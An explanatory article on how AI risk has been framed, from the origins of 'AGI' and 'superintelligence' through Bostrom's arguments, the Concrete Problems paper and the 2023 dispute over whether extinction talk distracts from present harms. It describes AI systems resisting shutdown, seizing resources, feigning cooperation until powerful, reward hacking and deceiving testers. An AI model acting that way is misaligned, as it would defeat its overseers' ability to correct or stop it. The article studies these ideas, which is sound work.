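# AGI and superintelligence versus near-term systems: how the risks of AI have been framed

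## What do AGI, superintelligence and near-term AI risk mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. For decades the best-known warnings about AI concerned one or both of these, and usually focused on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Other researchers studied near-term systems, which already exist or are expected by developers within a few years, and mostly wrote about harms such as biased decisions and lost privacy. After 2022 this division became harder to maintain, because people worried about catastrophe began to argue from tests of existing models and from what users did with them. Researchers still have no agreed definition of AGI and no accepted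 test for it, and "near-term risk" can mean several different things.

### Where the words came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper is mostly about the arms race that might follow if countries learned to make weapons with self-replicating molecular machines, and it treats advanced AI as another possible cause of such a race. Gubrud's AGI would rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as it could replace people, who get tired, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars". A country whose factories and armies ran without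 people could arm itself faster than any country had in earlier arms races.

The term was associated with danger from the start, but mainly the danger of states fighting each other. Gubrud only briefly discusses machines escaping human control.

AI researchers did not notice the paper, and a few years later some of them came up with the same phrase. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" was already in use, but he objected that it made everyone else's work, such as building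 a champion chess program, "weak AI", which seemed rude. Philosophers also already used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He had doubts about "general" too, since no real system will ever be good at everything.

AGI in this second sense was used to promote an unfashionable ambition. Goertzel remembers that if you talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". The term also lost its military setting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, repeats Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military".

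Superintelligence is the older idea. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published an article on what he called the ultraintelligent machine. He defined it, in a passage Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*, as a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people engage in. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and so on in what people now call an intelligence explosion. The argument depends largely on the word "all", because a machine that beat everybody at everything except designing machines would not meet the definition, and its existence would not imply an explosion.

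The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened this definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most capable people in "practically every field", from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. He leaves open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than one person at many others. The scientific community cannot hold a real-time conversation, for example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which took the subject to a general readership, similarly defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

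### Generality and level of ability

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser explains that ordinary AI, AGI and superintelligence don't belong on a single line, because how many things a system can do is a separate question from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, could barely write, yet people could ask them to do almost anything.

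Musser thinks the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" have recently merged, so that many people who say "AGI" mean something superhuman. This is partly carelessness, but there is also an argument for it. Gubrud already thought that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would also have fast arithmetic, direct access to databases and no need for rest, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. If that is right, there would hardly be a stage at which AGI was only as capable as humans.

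Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, made a grid of the two dimensions. Across the top they put generality, either narrow or general. Down the side they put performance against adults who have the relevant skill:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
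- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A general system gets the rating it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, comes out as superhuman and narrow. The ChatGPT of September 2023 wrote short essays competently but was weaker at most other things, so it counted as "Emerging AGI". Superintelligence is the corner of the grid that is both general and superhuman. (The calculator is not on the scale proper, since Morris and colleagues class it as "Narrow Non-AI".)

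The grid shows how people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that language models already were AGI, because they could handle such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues put that claim at the emerging level. Legg's usual definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits the competent level, and definitions based on replacing human labour fit the virtuoso level.

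The grid cannot settle a dispute, because its makers did not choose the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of ways to judge AGI claims, adds that no procedure governs how the levels or the tests might change, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the company that wrote the scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected instead that two values are too few for generality. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five steps. The labels can confuse even specialists. Morris and colleagues called the models of their day Emerging AGI as a whole and rated only a few of the models' skills as competent narrow AI, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says they placed those systems in competent narrow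 AI and not at any level of AGI.

Other researchers want to measure something else. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data, rather than intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asks for reliability and flexibility, and one of his proposed tests is to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a body. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they took their list of abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and would compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The 2023 grid, which Legg also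 worked on, uses skilled adults for comparison instead. For anything that takes training, beating the median school-leaver is much easier than beating the median practitioner.

OpenAI's release of its Astra model in September 2026 showed how widely verdicts on AGI can differ. The company suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business outlet, collected results for and against this claim. In abstract games without instructions, a descendant of Chollet's test, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. But the length of task it could handle alone fell from about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate to 70 minutes at 80 percent. The commentary concludes that so much disagreement proves AGI has not arrived. This doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently would go on disagreeing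 whatever the machine could do.

### What "near-term" runs together

"Near-term" has a similar problem. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the literature on AI and society and found that the distinction between near-term and long-term issues mixes up four things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. One author they cite defined near-term issues by date and long-term issues by the machines' capability. This confusion matters because some questions fit neither label neatly. For example, present-day software might entrench inequalities for generations, which would be a long-term effect of a near-term system.

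The dimensions that matter most in the argument about AI risk are the capability a warning assumes and the severity of the harm. The examples below draw partly on the lists of harms in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) and on Morris and colleagues' guesses about which risks appear at which level.

| Assumed capability | Little harm in itself | Serious but limited harm | Catastrophic harm |
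|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that exist now | A program in a test earns its reward by a trick its designers did not want | A biased hiring tool rejects qualified people | Terrorists use a model's help to make a biological weapon |
| Much more capable systems | A general assistant makes an ordinary mistake in someone's accounts | Expert-level AI puts most of a profession out of work | A superintelligence pursues goals that conflict with ours and nobody can stop it |

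All the examples in the upper row can be called "near-term risk". The hiring tool is a present harm, meaning damage that AI already does. The biological weapon is a possible catastrophe that could happen without AGI. It requires only an existing model and a person who wants to do harm, so researchers classify it as misuse. The program with the trick has hurt nobody, but it interests people because it may be an early sign of loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of their developers or users in ways people cannot stop or correct. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that arguments about advanced AI rely on such cases, in which a system learned to pursue the wrong reward or carried the wrong goal into a new setting.

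Unlike the other two, an early sign depends on the belief that the behaviour will persist or get worse as systems become more capable. A person can accept the experiment and still reject that belief. People misunderstand this kind of evidence when they cite the trick in the test as though it were already a harm, or dismiss it because it caused none.

The rows of the table overlap. Capability comes in degrees, and risk also depends on how much freedom people give a system. Morris and colleagues expected that most risks below the expert level would come from human actions, and that existential risks would mostly appear at the virtuoso and superhuman levels. They also thought fully autonomous AI was likely to work only at those upper levels. Companies have since begun selling agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, although there is no agreement that any model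 has reached those levels.

### Framing, and three meanings of "speculative"

Framing an issue means choosing which aspects to emphasize, and that choice affects which facts and remedies seem relevant. Suppose a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. If a newspaper presents this as a faulty product, the obvious remedy is a better filter. If it presents this as a weapons problem, readers will think of security agencies and controls on who may use the model. If it presents this as a sign that machines are surpassing their makers, the advice about the virus seems almost incidental, and the remedy that comes to mind is to stop building them.

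The name of a research field can also influence which risks get attention. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a broad definition of "AI safety", which covers any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, with a narrow one, which covers only work on catastrophes from future systems. They find that researchers often endorse the broad definition but act as if the narrow one were correct, so research on bias or privacy is treated as marginal. Such boundaries affect whom journalists and governments treat as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad definition, partly because they expect it to reduce more harm. That expectation is reasonable, but they support it with arguments rather than measurements.

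Critics of warnings about AGI have most often called them "speculative", which can mean at least two things. It can mean that there is no direct evidence yet, because nobody has seen the harm or the machine and the case rests on reasoning. Good acknowledged this about his own work when he titled it "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". It can also mean that the event is improbable. A risk can be speculative in one sense but not the other. Nobody has ever seen a full-scale nuclear war between two great powers, yet few people think the risk negligible. Astronomers have excellent evidence about large asteroid impacts but consider one very unlikely in any given century. Prunkl and Whittlestone combine the two meanings in their "certainty" dimension, which contrasts effects that are certain and well understood with those that are "uncertain and speculative".

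The last meaning is that the story sounds like fiction. Musser begins his article with HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Many readers will have come across the idea in these films before they heard any argument for it. The resemblance to fiction isn't evidence for or against the danger, but it does affect who is willing to be seen taking it seriously.

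Each complaint needs a different answer. If a model deceives its testers in an experiment, that is direct evidence that models can deceive, and a critic who said there was no evidence must concede the point. The experiment does not show how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on how people build, use and guard such systems. A critic who objected that it all sounds like a film may think so even more after reading about a model that lies. Whether the charge was fair before 2022, and whether the tests and incidents since then have answered it, depends on which complaint the critic meant.

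## Why was AI risk widely called speculative before 2022?

In the 2010s, people who talked about catastrophic risk from AI usually had Nick Bostrom's argument in mind. He published its core in a 2012 paper and expanded it in *Superintelligence* two years later. The argument concerned machines far more capable than any that existed, and many AI researchers, a Stanford panel and the White House replied that such machines were too far off to matter much yet. Bostrom's choice of subject may explain part of this response, but AI systems were also weak then, films had already made the idea look silly, and several of its most famous advocates had never worked on AI.

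### Bostrom's argument

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Its "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of this skill could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom argues that this holds even if there are objective moral facts and everyone who fully understood them would act on them, because a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. The thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that people could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked, and Bostrom suspected that human values would be harder to build in than a simple goal such as calculating pi.

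Bostrom then argues that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, which he calls instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you still exist, still have that goal, become smarter, and get better technology and more resources. A machine calculating pi would therefore have a reason to take matter and energy that people need, and to stop people from switching it off, even if it weren't conscious and didn't hate anyone. Giving a machine a modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. A machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. But a machine that has no easy way to get resources, or that faces rivals as powerful as itself, may not find it worthwhile to expand.

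Because of this limit, it matters how quickly one machine could pull ahead of everyone else. In the 2014 book, Bostrom defines the rate at which a machine's intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve further. While people do the work, effort grows slowly. Once the machine does most of the work, effort rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, intelligence grows only at a steady rate. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive, and that the leading project might gain a decisive advantage.

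Researchers in 2014 could test very little of this. Orthogonality is a claim about possibility, so argument is a reasonable way to support it. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version partly by pointing to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run. To observe instrumental convergence, researchers would have needed a system that understood that people could switch it off and could plan around this. The programs of the time played video games or labeled photographs and had no such understanding. To observe a takeoff, researchers would have needed a machine that could do AI research.

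The argument also includes a reason to distrust the most natural test, watching how a system behaves. Bostrom points out that a machine might cooperate with people only while cooperation was the best way to get more digits of pi, then turn on them. If he was right, good behavior in a weak system would be little evidence of how a strong one would behave. Bad behavior could still have supported his argument, but nobody had a system capable of the relevant kind.

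### How critics answered

The most famous reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to do anything productive about it now, and he was more worried about jobs. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, since translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anybody could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people did.

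Ng's comparison became broader as he repeated it. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that by March 2016 he was applying the Mars comparison to "worrying about killer robots today". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied it to worrying about "AI evil superintelligence". The original remark was about how one engineer should spend his time, while the later ones were about what anybody should worry about. The broader claim is harder to defend, because people can sensibly worry about a problem before engineers know what to do about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued similarly in a Robohub essay, calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

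Institutions were only slightly more careful. In September 2016, a panel of seventeen experts published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with self-sustaining long-term goals. The word "imminent" matters because the panel looked only as far as 2030, focused mostly on life in a North American city, and left out military uses. Elsewhere the panel went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". It also described AI systems as specialized tools that each took years of careful construction. This was accurate in 2016, but language models have since made it out of date.

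The White House's position appeared a month later, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's technology committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its reason, which people who quote this line often leave out, was that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that already existed and to fund research on longer-term capabilities. The committee agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, although a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. In another footnote, the committee questioned whether explosive growth in intelligence is possible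 and suggested that machines might keep improving gradually after they passed humans. In Bostrom's terms, this is the case in which recalcitrance keeps rising.

The committee was not really dismissing fears about superintelligence, and people who held those fears disagreed about its position. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on the subject for years, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the government had underestimated AI and so made weak recommendations. The committee's reasoning works well for research spending, but it would fail if the fears justified a burdensome measure that present risks did not, such as limits on building more capable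 systems.

Others objected instead that fears about future AI were drawing attention away from present problems. In *Nature* that same week, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate while hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI with no agreed way to assess its effects. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home despite their high risk, because the hospital had always put such patients straight into intensive care and so they rarely appeared in the relevant records. Crawford and Calo did not say that superintelligence was impossible, and they considered thought experiments valuable but insufficient. They did not measure how much attention the hypothetical cases had received.

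A fairly small group of American experts shaped all of these verdicts, so they were less independent than they look. Calo sat on the Stanford panel and helped organize the White House workshops. Brooks and Oren Etzioni, another prominent critic of Bostrom, were also on the panel, and the White House committee cited the panel's work.

The attitude lasted, and not only in the United States. In summer 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars, from fields including computing, literature and the social sciences, about the stories people tell about AI. Their paper, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Asked about superintelligence, almost all the scholars said that it belonged in fiction, and they mostly blamed Hollywood, the media and big technology companies for misleading the public. But Chubb and colleagues also write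 that the interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, and agreed only that it drew attention away from other things, so "almost all" may overstate the consensus. The study shows what these scholars believed about popular stories, but it did not measure the stories' effects on people.

### Describing the risk without superintelligence

Some researchers had already tried to describe the problem differently. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI, and Dario Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They explained that there was no need to bring in superintelligent agents, and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They wanted problems that people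 could experiment on immediately, and they illustrated five of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away candy wrappers but not a stray phone, and it can't ask somebody about every object.
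- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office, and the same habits are dangerous in a factory.

The problems are hard even in everyday examples like the vase. One fix is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings, but a robot trained to keep a room as it was will also stop other people from changing it. Another is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This requires a careful definition of "nothing", because a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. A third is to penalize the robot for having influence over its surroundings. But one standard measure of influence depends on how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence.

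*Concrete Problems* was a good answer to Ng, who had said that he couldn't see how to work on the problem productively. It also had more in common with Bostrom's work than its tone suggests. In 2016 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sent the White House a list of four "shovel ready" research topics for long-term concerns. The list, which MIRI reproduced, included scalable oversight and reward hacking, both of which are also in *Concrete Problems*. The two groups were recommending some of the same research, although the institute wanted to prepare for superintelligence and *Concrete Problems* aimed to make cleaning robots reliable. Amodei and colleagues also expected their problems to become more important as AI gained abilities and autonomy.

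The new description caught on among researchers. Some of them built small simulated worlds for testing the problems, including one in which a program has to get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a "landmark", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the robot as a teaching example. The new description didn't fully replace the old one, though. The 2021 guide also defines AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of creating AGI, even though the paper it praises set out to avoid that subject.

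Other researchers objected to sorting the whole field into near-term and long-term work. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists" and proposed ways to bring them together. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued a year later that describing the field as two camps was itself causing misunderstandings. Their main example is Etzioni, who had used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon and that Bostrom was therefore wrong about the threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and feasible yet, but they never properly argued about that.

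The division also hides people's reasons for their priorities. One researcher might study present harms because advanced AI is too hard to predict, and another because today's problems seem as serious as any that could come later. New evidence about AI progress should affect the first researcher's priorities much more than the second's. Prunkl and Whittlestone also worried that people would neglect risks in the middle, such as those from systems well beyond those of 2020 but nowhere near AGI. This now looks like their best point, because the systems that changed the debate after 2022 were of that kind when they first appeared. Prunkl and Whittlestone drew their evidence from reading the literature, so they could show that such confusions happened but not how common they were.

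### Did the framing cause the dismissal?

The weakness of AI systems is the cause with the most direct support, because critics cited it. Ng pointed to bad machine translation. In its submission to the White House, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that successes such as the Go program AlphaGo had misled people into thinking that AI had general intelligence. But this cause is hard to separate from how the risk was framed. Bad translation was a reason to doubt that superintelligence was near, so it counted against Bostrom's warning, but it was no reason to doubt that a cleaning robot might break a vase.

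Science fiction probably also made AI risk seem speculative. Ng talked about AI turning evil, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. Bostrom's argument doesn't require AI to be evil or sentient, and he opens his 2012 paper by warning readers not to imagine machines with human drives. These critics were responding to something closer to the films than to his paper. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said, "Fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs," but it also made the substantive objection that nobody had quantified the risk.

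Or perhaps many critics had never come across the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and found that 63 percent either had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those least worried about catastrophe also tended to know least about such ideas. This might be because people dismiss what they haven't read, or equally because only worried people bother to read it. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and their replies came well after ChatGPT's release. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both. These people seem to have taken catastrophic risks seriously despite their doubts about AGI.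 Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, had similarly accepted that widespread use of autonomous machines posed an existential danger but rejected the idea of runaway improvement.

Critics objected to who was giving the warnings. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were among the most visible, and a computing society's AI group told the White House that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". But Quartz lists Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, alongside Hawking among the scholars who were warning about AI in 2014. People still described the worry as something outsiders had invented, so either the famous names overshadowed Russell or the warnings were dismissed mainly for other reasons.

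The closest comparison comes from 2016, when officials and companies were presented with both descriptions of the risk. The scientific society that was skeptical of superintelligence asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The White House committee gave superintelligence little weight, but its report discussed the problems from *Concrete Problems*. X, the research company formerly called Google X, endorsed all five problems as the right challenges for people who make real products. These responses are what one would expect if the framing made a difference.

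The warm reception of *Concrete Problems* is weak evidence that people would have accepted Bostrom's conclusion if he had worded it better. X was a sister company of Google, where several of the paper's writers worked, and MIRI picked the submissions it published from 161 responses. More importantly, the paper made a smaller claim than Bostrom did. People could agree that robots shouldn't break vases without believing that humanity might go extinct, so the reception shows only that they would accept a modest claim about accidents.

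The complaint persisted after the systems improved. Newport wrote *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* well after the release of ChatGPT, in response to an interview the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave about his new book. Newport complained that Yudkowsky never made the case that anyone could build a superintelligence, and compared this to a lecture on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus by somebody who can't say how to clone one. This suggests that some people object to the subject itself, however capable the systems are. But Newport also believed that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true, so his essay is also consistent with the explanation that AI risk seemed speculative because the systems were weak.

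### What the framing gained

Talk of superintelligence also attracted support because the stakes were so high. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply" (quoted in Prunkl and Whittlestone). Hawking spoke about the end of humanity at the launch of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as The Conversation reported in October 2016, and the centre went on to study a wide range of issues, including near-term ones. Armstrong and a colleague at Google DeepMind worked out ways to keep a learning system from resisting interruption. Even Crawford and Calo mention the "red button" that Google proposed based on this work as an example of a company taking precautions. *Concrete Problems* left superintelligence out, but its discussion of side effects covers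 machines that prevent people from shutting them down, a behavior Bostrom had predicted.

Framing AI risk around AGI and superintelligence may have made the field less credible to most AI researchers, while it recruited the minority who did the early work. These effects are hard to compare because nobody knows how many of those recruits would have joined to work on near-term problems, such as making cleaning robots safe.

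A proper test would give similar people the same claim and evidence, from the same speaker, and change only the framing. Researchers have since run experiments on how to describe AI risk, but their subjects had already lived through the arrival of ChatGPT. Nobody ran the experiment on the officials and scientists whose reactions mattered in 2016, who had seen AI translate badly and play Go.

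## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2016, Crawford and Calo complained that hypothetical machines were overshadowing AI already in use. This became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023, when two warnings about advanced AI, both with famous signatories, appeared within ten weeks of each other. Critics replied that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, a claim researchers now call the distraction hypothesis. Experiments have found little sign of this effect in ordinary readers. The evidence on newspapers, research budgets and legislatures is much weaker, even though many critics worried most about regulation.

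### The dispute of 2023

The earlier warning was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two of its four central questions were about machine minds that might replace us and about losing control of civilization. The other two were about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter also called for independent audits, watermarks to identify synthetic material, and liability for harm caused by AI. These measures could help victims of deepfakes even if no machine ever escapes human control.

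The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models, and the researchers who wrote it criticized the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the harms to the actions of people and corporations deploying automated systems, and asked regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices. These requests overlap considerably with the letter's proposals for audits and liability. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, linked the two concerns. She had argued that existing AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war by influencing people's decisions,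 even without human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that lowering the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, but the center deliberately left this out of the statement itself. According to its *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement was meant to make this easier.

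In June, *Nature* responded with an editorial telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Its editors concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price's *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. That summer, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*'s *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They accused corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific" reports to steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, 2023) answered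 that people could discuss doomsday and present harms together.

Hanna and Bender claimed that the extinction risk is a fantasy, because language models cannot understand or reason, and that talking about it misdirects regulators. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a city could spend so much preparing for a real earthquake risk that it neglected its hospitals. Only the second claim is the distraction hypothesis, and evidence about what AI can do doesn't settle it.

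### The argument in steps

The hypothesis needs three premises:

1. Warnings about extinction make people pay more attention to existential risk.
2. That attention comes out of a limited supply, and present harms would otherwise have received it.
3. Because of this loss, people do less about present harms.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The problem is mostly with the second, because "attention" covers several things that are limited in different ways. Public concern may hardly be limited at all, since a person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction. Media coverage is more limited, but an article about extinction might replace one about climate change or football rather than one about biased software. Research money is limited in any given year, though a new cause can attract donors who would not have funded anything else. Lawmakers' time is probably the closest to fixed,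 since a legislature that spends a month on one AI bill has a month less for everything else, including other AI bills.

Talk of extinction could draw a parliament's attention away from present harms even if it does not distract readers from them. Most people who argued about this in 2023 did not say which kind of attention they meant.

### What headlines did to readers

The best evidence is about public concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits,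 and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In February, they were asked how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up several things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they used all three measures. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values in the last column. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

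| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
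| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven figures for immediate harm are positive, although only one of those is significant after adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

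The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses significance and is the only result in the table that looks like distraction. It didn't reappear in June. The published figures for June imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among the people in that study. But the two studies differed in two ways. Half of the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so the June study would have missed an effect found only in Britain. Also, each person in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in June rated all of them.

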